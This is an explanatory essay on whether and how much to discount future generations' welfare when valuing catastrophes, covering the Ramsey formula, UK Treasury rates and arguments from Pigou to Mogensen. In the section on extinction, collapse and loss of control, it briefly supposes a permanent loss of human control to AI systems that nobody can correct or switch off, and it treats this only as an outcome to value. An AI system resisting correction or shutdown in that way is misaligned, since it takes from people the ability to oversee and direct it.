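# Discounting the Welfare of Future Generations When Valuing Catastrophic Risks

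## What utility discounting is and what it does to the value of a catastrophe

Utility discounting means giving a person's welfare less weight the later that person lives. Welfare, which economists also call utility, is how well someone's life goes, as distinct from the money and goods they consume. Economists use utility discounting in models that compare costs today with benefits decades or centuries later, usually as a fixed yearly rate, δ. The rate has been controversial for about a century. In the 1920s, the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou and his colleague Frank Ramsey condemned it as irrational or indefensible, though Ramsey still included such a rate in part of his 1928 paper on saving, from which the modern models descend.

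Suppose a government can spend money this year to prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise strike in 200 years. People alive now would pay to benefit people who are not yet born. How much the government should spend depends on how bad the catastrophe would be, how likely the spending is to prevent it, and how much the welfare of people in the 2220s counts relative to welfare today. Modest disagreements about that last factor can affect the answer more than everything else in the calculation.

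### Three reasons to count a later benefit for less

The government might count the benefit for less for any of three reasons. First, the people who receive it will be richer. An extra £100 does less for a rich person than for a poor one, and if consumption per person grows by 1.5 percent a year, people 200 years from now will consume about twenty times as much as people today. Second, those people may never exist. Some other disaster could end humanity in the meantime, and then the money would have bought nothing. Third, the benefit comes later. Only this third reason is pure time preference, which means giving less weight to a person in 2226 even if that person will certainly exist and will be no richer than people are now.

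Doubt about whether a distant effect will happen is easy to confuse with pure time preference. *The Further Future* (Parfit 1983) separates them using the example of escaped radiation. If radiation escaped next year, there would be no adequate defence against it. If it escaped in 400 years, someone might have invented a countermeasure or a cure by then, so it would be much less likely to kill people. This is a reason to expect fewer deaths from the later escape, but not a reason to care less about the deaths that do occur.

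Much of the quarrel between economists and philosophers also comes from confusion about what is being discounted. Broome (1994), in *Discounting the Future*, pointed out that economists typically discount commodities, the goods that people buy and sell, while the philosophers who object to discounting typically have people's well-being in mind. It is consistent to discount commodities but not well-being. A bottle of wine in 2226 can be worth less than a bottle today because the drinker will have plenty of wine, even if the drinker's welfare counts in full. Broome used the name "pure discounting" only for discounting well-being. He thought that most economists do not approve of it, and that many put a pure discount rate in their formulas only for generality, since they can set it to zero. In practical work, economists rarely deal with well-being at all and use prices as a shortcut, because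 nobody can trace a new road's effects on every person's life at every date.

### The Ramsey formula

The shortcut needs a rate at which to discount goods, and the standard way to get one is the Ramsey formula. *Discounting for Public Policy* (2017), a survey of the field by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, sets out the formula. Society could give up k units of consumption today so that someone t years from now can have one unit more, and the discount rate follows from the value of k at which this trade just breaks even.

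Start with the loss. An extra unit of consumption adds some amount of welfare to a person's life, and that amount shrinks as the person gets richer. Write it u′(c) for someone who consumes c. Today's people consume c₀, so they lose k × u′(c₀). The later person consumes c_t and gains u′(c_t), and if society discounts welfare at the rate δ, it multiplies that gain by e^(−δt). The trade breaks even when

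k = e^(−δt) × u′(c_t) / u′(c₀).

Now suppose that consumption grows at a yearly rate g, and that each 1 percent rise in consumption lowers the value of an extra unit by η percent. Then the ratio u′(c_t)/u′(c₀) equals e^(−ηgt), and the two exponents add up to give k = e^(−(δ + ηg)t). The rate at which an extra unit of consumption loses value is therefore

r = δ + ηg.

Here r is the consumption discount rate, which combines all the reasons for discounting. The utility discount rate δ is the part that applies to welfare itself. The product ηg is the part that comes from people getting richer, where g is how fast their consumption grows and η is how steeply the value of an extra unit falls as it does. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra unit to them if η is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2. One way to find out what η a person accepts is Arthur Okun's leaky bucket,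 a thought experiment in which some money is lost when it is transferred from rich to poor. In Greaves's version, one person has £100,000 and another has £20,000. The first loses £40,000, but the second receives only £10,000 of it. Anyone who thinks the result is exactly as good as the starting point accepts an η of about 1.2 in the utilitarian model.

The climate economist William Nordhaus used a δ of 1 percent, growth of 2 percent and an η of 2, so his r is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 percent. Nicholas Stern, who led the British government's review of the economics of climate change, used a δ of 0.1 percent, growth of 1.3 percent and an η of 1, so his r is 1.4 percent. These inputs come from a table in *Discounting for climate change*, the preprint of Greaves's survey. An extra unit of consumption a century from now has a weight of 0.007 at Nordhaus's rate and 0.25 at Stern's. Greaves attributes their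 disagreement about how much to spend on climate policy almost entirely to that gap.

Most of the gap between Stern and Nordhaus, though, comes from ηg rather than pure time preference. Of the 3.6 percentage points, ηg accounts for 2.7 and δ for only 0.9. Stern's δ of 0.1 percent, as Greaves notes, is an allowance for the chance that humanity dies out, so his rate of pure time preference is zero. Whether δ should include such an allowance is a separate question.

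HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, part of the British government's rules for appraising public spending, separates catastrophic risk from pure time preference. Its discount rate of 3.5 percent is the sum of 0.5 percent for pure time preference, 1 × 2 percent for people growing richer, and 1 percent for catastrophic risk, a term it calls L. Because L also covers natural disasters that people survive and a small premium for economy-wide risk, it is not an official estimate that humanity has a 1 percent chance of ending each year.

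The Green Book discounts health effects at only 1.5 percent, which is its ordinary rate without ηg, on the grounds that the wealth effect is not relevant to health. A year of healthy life does not benefit someone less because they are richer. The same reasoning applies to catastrophes that kill. Applying Nordhaus's 5 percent to future deaths treats lives like consumption goods, which add less to welfare as people get richer. The right starting point for valuing lives is the welfare sum from which the Ramsey formula is derived, where the only discount is δ, plus any allowance for extinction.

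Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for HM Treasury, recommended keeping δ at 0.5 percent, raising η to 1.25 and lowering g to 1.5 percent. They also recommended subtracting 0.5 points for rare economic disasters, which brings their calculated rate to 1.875 percent before any adjustment for the risk of a particular project. They subtract this term because people who survive a disaster are poorer and benefit more from whatever earlier generations saved for them, which is a reason to discount goods less. L is added because a disaster that leaves nobody alive is a reason to discount goods more. For effects more than 125 years away, Freeman and Groom call for an explicit analysis of welfare instead of a centrally set rate.

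Some economists infer δ from people's behaviour, chiefly interest rates and saving, and others choose it on ethical grounds. The inference is indirect because a market return is at best evidence about r, and the δ it implies depends on η. A return of 5 percent with growth of 2 percent implies a δ of 1 percent if η is 2, and a δ of 3 percent if η is 1.

### Compounding and the cap on the future

The difference between a discount rate of 1 percent and one of 3 percent matters over long periods because the discount compounds. At a discount rate of δ, welfare t years from now has the weight e^(−δt), which gives the following values.

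| Years from now | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1% | δ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.002 |
| 500 | 0.61 | 0.007 | 0.0000003 |

At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, sparing one person a painful year now is worth more than sparing 2.6 million people the same year five centuries from now. Parfit gave a more extreme example, writing that a 5 percent rate makes a single death next year outweigh a billion deaths four centuries from now. His figure is somewhat too high. With yearly compounding, one death next year counts for as much as about 285 million deaths in 400 years, and the number reaches a billion only after about 426 years. This correction hardly makes a 5 percent discount on deaths easier to defend.

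The weights also put a ceiling on what the entire future can be worth. Suppose that population and average welfare stay constant for ever, and take one year of everybody's present welfare as the unit. A year of welfare at time t then contributes e^(−δt). Adding up these contributions from now onwards without end gives

∫ e^(−δt) dt = 1/δ.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) contrasts this discounted sum with Ramsey's undiscounted one. If welfare stays constant, the entire future is worth 1,000 years of present welfare at a δ of 0.1 percent, 100 years at 1 percent, and about 33 years at 3 percent. The 3 percent figure is almost the same whether humanity survives for a thousand years or a billion. The first century accounts for just under 10 percent of the total at a δ of 0.1 percent, 63 percent at 1 percent, and 95 percent at 3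 percent.

The cap depends on total welfare staying constant over time. If total welfare grows at a steady rate n, because there are more people or because their lives get better, the future is worth 1/(δ − n) years of current welfare. A δ of 1 percent with growth of half a percent gives 200 years rather than 100, and if n is at least as large as δ, there is no cap. Such growth cannot plausibly continue forever, but a few centuries of it would raise the total substantially.

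If δ is zero and welfare is constant, the value of the future is one year's welfare multiplied by the number of years humanity lasts. If humanity lasts forever, the total is infinite, and some economists take that as a reason for a positive δ. Greaves thinks the most powerful practical reply is Partha Dasgupta's, that an arbitrarily small positive rate would make the total finite. A rate that small would put the cap on the future's value so high that it would never affect a decision.

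Freeman and Groom give the plausible values of δ for Britain as "0 or 0.5%". For a 30-year road scheme, using 0.5% instead of 0 lowers the weight of the final year's benefits by about 14 percent, well within the error of most traffic forecasts. For the survival of humanity, using 0.5% caps the value of the future at 200 years' worth of welfare, while using 0 sets no cap.

### Extinction, collapse and permanent loss of control

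The word "catastrophe" covers outcomes that δ affects very differently. In extinction, humanity ends and no later people exist. In a collapse, people survive, but many fall below the needs threshold, the level of welfare at which a person's basic needs are met. In a permanent loss of control, humans survive but can no longer direct their own future, for instance because AI systems that nobody can correct or switch off make the important decisions.

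Extinction in T years removes all welfare from then on, so the discounted loss is e^(−δT)/δ. A collapse removes part of welfare for a limited period, and a permanent loss of control removes a fraction of it forever. The table below gives the discounted loss from one example of each, and from an ordinary bad year for comparison, in years of present welfare. It again assumes that population and welfare would stay constant without the catastrophe. The sizes of the collapse and the loss of control are invented for illustration.

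| Event | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1% | δ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction in 200 years | 819 | 14 | 0.08 |
| Extinction in 20 years | 980 | 82 | 18 |
| Collapse in 20 years that halves welfare for 50 years | 24 | 16 | 7 |
| Permanent loss of control in 20 years that lowers welfare by a tenth | 98 | 8 | 2 |
| One bad year, 20 years from now, that costs a tenth of that year's welfare | 0.098 | 0.082 | 0.055 |

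Raising δ from 0.1 to 3 percent reduces the discounted loss from the bad year by less than half. People who disagree sharply about δ can therefore agree about most harms of the next few decades, where errors in predicting the harm will usually be larger than the effect of the rate. The same change in δ divides the discounted loss from extinction in 20 years by more than fifty, because at the low rate nearly all of that loss is welfare far in the future. The loss at 3 percent still equals 18 years of everyone's welfare, so a person who discounts at that rate has plenty of reason to prevent an extinction that is close.

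Raising the utility discount rate δ from 0.1 to 3 percent reduces the present value of the loss from extinction in 200 years from 819 years of present welfare to about one month, a factor of roughly ten thousand. If government spending would lower the probability of that extinction by one in a thousand, the present generation should be willing to give up almost ten months of its total welfare for it at 0.1 percent, about five days at 1 percent, and some 43 minutes at 3 percent. No realistic improvement in the estimates of cost or probability would make up for a difference of that size.

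The rate also affects how much worse one catastrophe is than another, and sometimes which of them is worse. Extinction in 20 years is about forty times as bad as the collapse in the table at a rate of 0.1 percent, but less than three times as bad at 3 percent. The ranking of the collapse and the loss of control reverses. The loss of control, a permanent reduction of a tenth, is four times as bad as the severe fifty-year collapse at 0.1 percent and about a quarter as bad at 3 percent. Someone dividing a fixed budget between reducing these two risks would therefore have to take a position on δ.

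If a collapse reduces consumption, g in the Ramsey formula is negative, and so is ηg. With an η of 1.25, a person whose consumption has halved gains about 2.4 times as much welfare from an extra unit as before. Food, seed or medicine stored for the survivors can therefore deserve more weight than the same goods today, even if δ is well above zero. This does not apply to extinction, which leaves no survivors to use the stores. The collapse figures in the table are a minimum in one respect, because they assume a full recovery after 50 years. If a collapse made later extinction more likely, the loss from collapse would also include part of the loss from extinction, and that part would be very sensitive to δ.

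Permanent loss of control is the hardest of the three to value. The table assumes that a tenth of welfare is lost, but this is a guess, and nobody knows the true fraction. If people's lives became worse than no life at all, the fraction would exceed one, and the outcome would be worse than extinction at every discount rate. If people stayed comfortable, the fraction might be close to zero, and the welfare sum would then show hardly any loss whatever the value of δ. Many would still think that something terrible had happened. They would have to say either that governing one's own future is part of a life going well, so the fraction was never close to zero, or that it matters in addition to welfare, in which case a discount rate on welfare does not determine how much the loss should count.

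## The case for equal weight, from Pigou to the present

Moral philosophers broadly agree that the rate of pure time preference should be zero, as Mogensen notes in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, though he thinks a positive rate is justifiable. Explicit arguments for zero are rarer than this agreement would suggest. Broome (1992), in *Counting the Cost of Global Warming*, remarked that few supporters of a zero rate had felt the need to defend it. Several of the best-known statements also concern a different question, whether it is irrational for people to care less about their own future, and further argument is needed to get from that to what a government owes people not yet born.

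### Sidgwick's two claims

Henry Sidgwick, the Cambridge philosopher who wrote *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), held that people should care as much about their feelings next year as about their feelings in the next minute, provided they can be equally sure of both. About posterity, he wrote that a person's happiness has the same value "from a universal point of view" whenever that person lives. He made an exception for uncertainty, including uncertainty about whether later people will exist, so his view allowed for the risk of extinction from the beginning.

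The claim about a single life concerns prudence, since the person who waits is also the person who benefits, whereas the claim about posterity concerns different people. The claim about posterity also depends heavily on the words "from a universal point of view". Broome calls it incontrovertible as it stands, because a universal point of view has to be impartial about time. But a generation deciding how much to save might ask why it must adopt that point of view.

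Economists of the period worked mainly on prudence. William Stanley Jevons wrote in 1871 that a person who spreads a stock of goods over n days gets the most from it when

v₁p₁q₁ = v₂p₂q₂ = … = vₙpₙqₙ.

Here v is the pleasure from the last portion consumed on a given day, p is the probability of getting it, and q is the fraction of its appeal that remains after the delay. Jevons thought it reasonable to take account of p, but he held that a person of perfect good sense would leave out q. According to Callender's *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, most writers of the time treated impatience as a flaw of character or psychology. They attributed it especially to the labouring classes and, in Jevons's case, the Irish.

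### Pigou's telescope

Pigou (1920), in *The Economics of Welfare*, attributed people's preference for present over future satisfaction to poor foresight rather than bad character. His argument appears in a chapter on whether money can measure satisfaction. What people will pay for a thing shows how much they desire it, and Pigou thought desire was usually a good enough guide to the satisfaction they would get. He made one important exception, for the future, and argued for it as follows.

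1. Generally speaking, everybody prefers a present pleasure to an equal future one, even when the future one is certain.
2. This preference does not make the present pleasure any larger. The two are equal by stipulation, so it would be self-contradictory to say that one exceeds the other.
3. The fault must therefore lie in how people see the future. Their "telescopic faculty" is defective, and future pleasures look smaller than they are. Pigou took it as proof that past pleasures shrink in the same way.
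4. Replacing present pleasures with equal future ones would cause no net dissatisfaction. A man who has to wait until next year is frustrated now, but next year he will prefer having the pleasure then to having already had it.
5. People who divide their resources according to this preference therefore end up with less satisfaction than they could have had. The preference is "wholly irrational".

Pigou's example is a man who discounts future satisfactions at 5 percent a year, even when they are certain to occur. He will work for a benefit ten years away only if the work yields at least 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, times as much satisfaction as the same effort would yield now. If he is offered 1 unit today or 1.6 units in ten years, he takes the 1 unit and gives up more than a third of the satisfaction he could have had.

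Pigou's argument is weakest where it infers faulty eyesight from impatience. A man might know exactly how pleasant next year's holiday will be and still care less about it than about a holiday tomorrow. His estimate would be correct, and any mistake would lie in how much he cares. Pigou's comparison with the past does not help much either. People care less about a painful operation once it is over, and few would call their relief an error of perception. Pigou can still say that the impatient man ends up with less satisfaction in total, but he has to add that a rational person wants the larger total.

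### From one life to the next

Pigou thought that even a person who saw the future clearly would save too little for the distant future, because people die. The returns on a long investment go to somebody else, perhaps a close heir or a remote stranger "about whom he scarcely cares at all". Financial markets help a little. If £100 invested today will grow at 5 percent for fifty years, the investor can sell the claim for £105 after one year instead of waiting the full fifty, but a man who plants a forest on his own estate has no such market.

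This objection differs from Pigou's complaint that our "telescopic faculty" is defective. Imagine a landowner who decides not to plant oaks that his great-grandchildren would fell. He may judge their pleasure at its full size and care less about it only because it is theirs. Pigou's second step does not apply to the landowner, who never claimed that a present pleasure was larger. The fourth step fails too. When one man waits a year, his later satisfaction makes up for his earlier frustration, but the landowner would pay for the trees and somebody else would get the timber. Pigou's argument about defective foresight therefore does not show that the landowner has made a mistake.

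To criticise the landowner, Pigou needs the moral premise that welfare counts the same whoever has it, or at least that the state should count it so. He held a general view of this kind. Aldrich (2023), in *Good, Economic Welfare, and the National Dividend*, traces Pigou's economics to his early essays on ethics, in which the goal of practical ethics is the greatest possible amount of goodness and the only good things are states of conscious life. If goodness adds up across people, a loss to a great-grandchild reduces the total as much as the same loss to the landowner. Yet when Pigou asked in those essays whether one person's good could compete with another's, his main conclusion was only that the idea involved no self-contradiction, which is consistent with the view that people may favour their own.

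Pigou kept the two faults apart when he turned to policy, writing that the state should protect the future to some degree against both "our irrational discounting" and "our preference for ourselves over our descendants". He called government "the trustee for unborn generations as well as for its present citizens", with a duty to defend exhaustible resources, by legislation if necessary. He had in mind mining methods that bury usable coal for ever, fishing that ignores breeding seasons, and fast ships that burned enormous quantities of coal to cut an hour off the crossing to New York, perhaps preventing a descendant from crossing at all. He also saw a case for encouraging investments that pay off only after many years.

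He did not ask the state to treat a given amount of wealth as equally important at every date, because production might develop in unexpected ways and nations, and eventually humanity, will die out. These are reasons to discount goods or to allow for extinction, and they are compatible with a pure time preference of zero. He also warned that people might work less if the state compelled them to save more.

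### Ramsey in print and after dinner

Ramsey's condemnation of discounting is shorter and more famous. In his 1928 paper on how much a nation should save, he called it "ethically indefensible" and said that it "arises merely from the weakness of imagination". As Broome observes, Ramsey simply asserts both the moral claim and the psychological one. He does not argue that a failure of imagination explains every preference for the present, or that someone with a vivid imagination would have to give later people equal weight.

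Three years earlier Ramsey had sounded quite different. On 28 February 1925 he told the Apostles, a secret discussion society at Cambridge, that he drew his picture of the world in perspective, with human beings in the foreground and the stars "as small as threepenny bits". He applied the same perspective to time, saying that the world would eventually cool and everything would die, but that this was a long way off and "its present value at compound interest is almost nothing".

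In *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, the economist Partha Dasgupta (2023) considers three explanations for the difference between Ramsey's talk and his paper. Ramsey may have changed his mind, or he may have presented a more respectable view for a journal. Dasgupta finds the third explanation entirely convincing. It comes from the economist Ken-Ichi Akao, who suggests that Ramsey was describing his personal discount rate in the talk, and in the paper the rate that a society should use.

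Akao's reading fits the image of perspective. Someone who draws a distant star as small as a coin does not believe it is that small, and someone who feels almost nothing about the end of the world can still think a government should count its victims in full. On this reading, however, equal weight is a rule only for public decisions. Its defenders must then explain why officials may not share the perspective of the citizens they serve, and Ramsey's 1928 remark about imagination does not explain this.

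### Time as a stand-in for other things

The economist Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit set out the modern case in "Against the Social Discount Rate" (1992). People who say that later effects matter less usually have a reason other than time itself in mind, such as lower probability, the greater wealth of later people, or the return that early money can earn. Cowen and Parfit would count each of these directly, at its actual size, and apply no further discount for time. Parfit's "An Attack on the Social Discount Rate" (1981) had already rejected these justifications for a general discount, along with the appeal to special relations.

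A yearly discount rate is a poor substitute for counting risk, investment returns and growing wealth directly, because they do not change at a steady yearly rate. A container of radioactive waste, for example, may become more likely to leak as it corrodes. Returns on investment apply only to some benefits. Parfit (1983), in *Energy policy and the further future*, distinguished capital that people can reinvest from benefits such as health or a clean environment. Someone who receives £1,000 in 2026 instead of 2046 can earn twenty years of interest on it, but nobody can invest a year without pain to gain two such years later. The ηg term in the Ramsey formula already accounts for growing wealth, so raising δ because later people will be rich counts their wealth twice.

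The same argument applies to distance in space. Nobody proposes that harm should count for less by some percentage per yard, even though people often know less about the effects of their acts far away and have fewer obligations to those who live there. If a British factory poisons a river in another country, the distance may affect how many people the poison reaches, but it does not make the people it reaches any less ill.

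One argument for high discount rates is that they protect the environment. The environmental economists David Pearce, Edward Barbier and Anil Markandya pointed out that low rates encourage investment, which speeds up growth, and growth tends to damage the environment. Low rates might therefore leave later people worse off. Broome replies that this can happen only if the appraisal leaves out the pollution. The remedy is to count the pollution, because a higher δ would merely give less weight to the people who suffer from it.

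This is a strong case against using δ as a rough allowance for everything that tends to change with time. It is weaker against someone who says that lateness itself matters, because it works by removing other reasons for discounting. Broome thinks the utilitarian tradition puts the burden of proof on that person, but people outside the tradition may not see why it should.

Broome looked for a positive argument for equal weight, starting with an analogy to distance. Suppose a value function gives people in India less weight than people in Britain, and a British woman moves to India and is exactly as well off there as before. Her move lowers total value even though nobody gains or loses. Now suppose that a person could live either today or 200 years from now, equally well and with no effect on anyone else. At a δ of 1 percent, the later life has only 14 percent of the value of the earlier one.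 Anyone who believes that the goodness of an outcome depends only on how well off people are must reject both results. A committed discounter can reject that principle and insist that living sooner is better. Broome did not know how to settle the matter and suspended judgement.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asks what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. He argues that people ignorant of their own generation would refuse to discount, because future people could discount the present with as much justification as people today could discount the future. Broome thinks Rawls is mistaken, because a constant yearly discount singles out no generation. Each generation counts a little less than the one before and a little more than the one after, so people who did not know their generation could all accept the rule.

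People who discount future welfare at a rate δ might regret it, because the rule also obliges every generation to value its predecessors' welfare above its own. Broome's example is Shakespeare, who seems to have thought that literary immortality was a great benefit to an author. If he was right, people can still benefit him by spreading his fame. He lived about 400 years ago, so at a δ of 1 percent his welfare would have about 55 times the weight of a living person's. Broome thinks it more plausible that each generation would discount in both directions from its own position. But then different generations would use different weights, and a positive δ would express each generation's attachment to itself and would no longer be a shared measure of how good an outcome is.

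### Discounting people who are alive together

The Shakespeare problem also arises among the living. Broome noted that if a person's weight depends on date of birth, each cohort has to value older people, many of them still alive, above itself. The economist John Quiggin turned this into a general argument against discounting in a 2007 blog post, *Discounting and impatience with overlapping generations*. He pointed out that children alive at the time had a reasonable chance of living to 2100, so the "future generations" economists referred to when discussing that date included some people who were already at school.

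Suppose Ruth was born in 1975 and her daughter, Maya, in 2000. In 2026, a clinic can afford only one of two programmes, both certain to work. One would give Ruth an extra healthy year at age 70, and the other would give Maya the same.

| | Ruth | Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Year in which she turns 70 | 2045 | 2070 |
| Weight of the extra year with no discount | 1 | 1 |
| Weight at 3% a year by calendar date, counted from 2026 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
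| Weight at 3% a year by age, counted from birth | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Without a discount, the programmes are equally valuable. If the clinic discounts by calendar date, Ruth's year is worth more than twice as much as Maya's, though both women are alive and would receive the same benefit at the same point in their lives. Quiggin (2012), in *“Future generations” are already here*, makes a similar comparison for whole lives. At a 3 percent discount rate, with 25 years between generations, the lifetime welfare of people aged 50 or more counts twice as much as their children's and four times as much as their grandchildren's. He concludes that no form of utilitarianism that values all living people equally can discount future utility.

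A reader who commented on the post objected that the young have more life ahead of them. That is true, and Maya's future still counts for more in total after discounting. If both women live to 80, Ruth has 29 years left and Maya has 54, which at 3 percent are worth about 19 and 27 years of present welfare. Another reader replied that Quiggin was comparing whole lives. The distinction matters for the clinic's choice because Maya's longer future does not explain why an identical year at 70 should count for less when she gets it than when Ruth does.

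A better reply for a defender of discounting is that a discount by calendar date does not depend on who somebody is. If Ruth and Maya both have a headache in 2040, the headaches have the same weight. The inequality appears only when someone adds up each woman's welfare over her life or compares the women at the same age. Quiggin's argument therefore depends on his assumption that people care about their welfare over a lifetime, and that fairness between people means fairness between lives. This assumption is plausible, and most people who think about pensions or schooling reason in that way. Someone who thinks that only the welfare at each moment matters, and not whose life it belongs to, can resist the argument.

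Quiggin (2008), in *Equity between overlapping generations*, also extends the argument beyond people now alive. He starts from standard conditions on a ranking of social outcomes, including Pareto optimality, which rules out making some people worse off for nobody's benefit. He concludes that only equal weights, whatever a person's date of birth, are consistent with utilitarianism for everyone alive at any given time. In an informal version, Maya should count as much as Ruth, Maya's child as much as Maya, and so on. Someone who accepts equal weight at every step must give Maya's descendant born in 2225, nine steps of 25 years later, the same weight as Maya, whereas a yearly discount of 3 percent would give that descendant about a thousandth of her weight.

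The chain works for a ranking that every generation is supposed to share, but it works less well against people who openly favour their own contemporaries. Ruth could give equal weight to everyone alive in her lifetime, including Maya, and less to those who come afterwards, even though Maya will live alongside some of them. A government that uses a constant δ cannot give this defence, because its discount starts next year and already weights Ruth and her daughter differently.

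### If impatience is not irrational

Most economists have since abandoned Pigou's claim that it is irrational to discount one's own future at all. The modern standard, which goes back to a 1937 model by Paul Samuelson and a 1955 theorem by Robert Strotz, lets people discount as steeply as they like provided the rate stays constant. Callender explains the reasoning with a choice between $100 soon and $110 a week later. Suppose a woman values a reward at half if it is one week away, and no less if it is two weeks away. She takes $100 today over $110 next week, which is worth $55 to her now. But she prefers $110 in two weeks to $100 in one week, because the $110 is worth $55 to her now and the $100 is worth $50. If she discounts the same way a week from now, she will change her mind, and someone who knew this could profit from it.

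Callender doubts that even this makes her irrational. Few people meet someone who can predict exactly when they will change their minds, and people often have good reasons to change them. A man who buys a bright orange car only because he wanted one ten years ago is odder than a man whose tastes have changed. Callender also cites a field experiment in rural Nigeria by Janssens and colleagues, in which 43.4 percent of participants were inconsistent over time about the same dated rewards. Some of the inconsistency accompanied cash shortages after unexpected falls in income, when it is sensible to want money sooner.

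Callender makes the more serious challenge to Pigou by questioning the idea, shared by Sidgwick and Rawls, that mere position in time is no reason to care more or less about something. He grants that this may hold for time imagined without uncertainty, ageing, anticipation or death. But real people always face these things together with time, and he sees little reason for them to follow advice meant for creatures who do not. He also describes a person who can use opera tickets either this month or next, when the dates are otherwise equally good. Preferring this month is arbitrary but seems permissible.

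Pigou anticipated part of this. He compared "satisfactions, not objects that yield satisfactions", and assumed they were certain. If ageing will make a person enjoy a trip less, Pigou would count the satisfaction as smaller. The opera tickets show at most that people may favour the present when two options are otherwise equal, which does not justify the impatient man's choice to give up 1.6 units for 1. Callender's objections do more to weaken Pigou's claim about what people are actually like. Someone who takes $100 today may expect to be poorer or dead next year, and no ordinary experiment can remove every such consideration. Observed impatience is therefore weak evidence that people have a defective telescopic faculty.

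Regret is better evidence. In the 2007 version of his post on his own site, Quiggin observed that people often consume hastily and regret it later, and he compared this with social decisions that favour those who currently hold power over the future. Callender points out that someone who discounts at a steep constant rate can feel the same regret after spending a fortune in one weekend and facing the bills on Monday. That spending counts as a mistake under Pigou's standard but not under the modern one. But regret alone cannot show that a person's later preferences should override their earlier ones. The comparison also fails between generations, because the people who bear the consequences are not the people who did the consuming.

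If Callender is right, Pigou loses one of his reasons for saying that people save too little for their own old age, but he keeps the trusteeship. The landowner who refused to plant oaks made no error of prudence, and the case against him depended on the premise that his great-grandchildren's welfare counts as much as his own. Callender confines his argument to individuals, and his reasons are hard to extend to generations. A person ages and changes between 30 and 70, but a 30-year-old in 2226 will be no older than a 30-year-old today. The clinic could accept that Ruth and Maya each care less about their later years, and discount by age, as in the last row of the table. Both extra years would then have a weight of 0.12, and the clinic would still have no reason to put Ruth's first.

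## The case for favouring nearer generations

The most promising defence of a positive δ appeals to what philosophers call agent-relative reasons, which depend on who is acting. A father can care more about his daughter than about a neighbour's daughter without thinking that the neighbour's child is worth less, and he would expect the neighbour to have the opposite preference. Similarly, a year of good life in 2226 is as valuable as a year today, but people alive now may care more, or perhaps should care more, about the generations closer to them. Pigou's landowner, who would not plant oaks for his great-grandchildren, could defend himself in this way without misjudging anyone's pleasure.

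Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, develops the idea at length. The philosopher Simon Caney had argued that when a person lives does not affect how deserving they are or how pressing their needs are, and so cannot lower their moral status. Mogensen replies that he cares more about his wife than about anyone else, without thinking that other people have a lower moral status or that everyone must value her as he does.

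Whether a discount rate can express such reasons depends on what the weighted sum of people's welfare measures. If it measures how good an outcome is impartially, a lower weight for later people implies that their welfare is worth less. Kelleher (2017), in *Pure Time Preference in Intertemporal Welfare Economics*, argues that philosophers have attributed this sort of commitment to economists, who need not accept it. Economists kept the mathematical structure of Ramsey's theory, but not necessarily his utilitarianism. The weights could instead represent how much a particular decision-maker has reason to care about each person. Kelleher concludes that pure time preference might be defensible in some circumstances, but also sets out an argument, suggested by a chapter in a report of the UN's climate panel, that would be decisive against much of its present use in economics if it is sound.

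A government that justifies discounting by partiality towards nearer generations can claim that people now alive are entitled to choose its preferred policy, but not that the policy has the best outcome.

### Later generations as distant kin

Mogensen calls his version "discounting for kinship". The people born into the next generation are our children, or our nephews and nieces. Ordinary morality allows people to favour their children strongly and their grandchildren somewhat less, and the permission weakens with each further generation. Kinship here includes whatever relationships give members of a family reason to favour one another, not just shared genes. Living through the same historical moment might also create a bond, but Mogensen thinks it is too weak to support a discount rate that makes any difference.

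The rate δ discounts welfare according to when it occurs, but kinship depends on whose welfare it is. Ruth's tie to her daughter Maya will be as strong in 2070, when Maya is 70, as in 2045, when she is 45, so it gives Ruth no reason to count Maya's health for less at the later date. A discount based on kinship would reduce the weight on welfare in steps, from one generation to the next, and a smooth yearly rate can only approximate it.

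A more serious difficulty is that most future people are somebody else's descendants. A British voter might have to choose between paying for clinics in Ethiopia now and preventing floods there in 2126. If she has no relatives in Ethiopia, kinship gives her no reason to prefer either group, so her δ for this choice is zero. Mogensen responds that climate policy concerns what "the world community now" should do, rather than what an individual should do, and every future person will descend from that community.

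Mogensen uses a rescue case to explain how a group could have reasons to favour its members' children. Hiroko's son Kasei, Nadezhda's daughter Nikki and a stranger called Zoya are drowning. Neither woman can save anyone alone, but together they can save exactly two people. Hiroko has no reason to prefer Nikki to Zoya, and Nadezhda has no reason to prefer Kasei to Zoya. Yet the two women together seem to have most reason to save Kasei and Nikki. In the same way, all living people together might have most reason to care about the next generation, because its members are their children. Mogensen leaves open who belongs to the world community, whether it is an agent, and exactly how parents' reasons become reasons for a group that is not itself a parent.

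Mogensen does not say how fast concern should fall. If it halves with each generation, and generations are 30 years apart, then e^(−30δ) = 1/2, so δ = ln 2 / 30, or about 2.3 percent a year. That is well above Nordhaus's rate, which Greaves gives as 1 percent and Mogensen as 1.5 percent.

But the number of a person's descendants can double with each generation as their relatedness to that person halves. If every couple has two children, and a person's descendants do not have children with one another, concern changes across generations as follows.

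| Descendants | Years from now | Concern for each | Number | Total concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 30 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| Grandchildren | 60 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 |
| Great-grandchildren | 90 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 |
| Tenth generation | 300 | 1/1,024 | 1,024 | 1 |

The person discounts each descendant at 2.3 percent a year but gives every generation as a whole the same weight. Counting from the descendant's side gives the same result. A great-grandchild has an eighth of a full tie to each of eight great-grandparents, which adds up to one full tie. This holds even after family lines cross, because someone who descends from the same ancestor by two routes counts twice in that ancestor's total. A society in which everyone discounts their own descendants at 2.3 percent a year may therefore have no collective reason to discount anybody.

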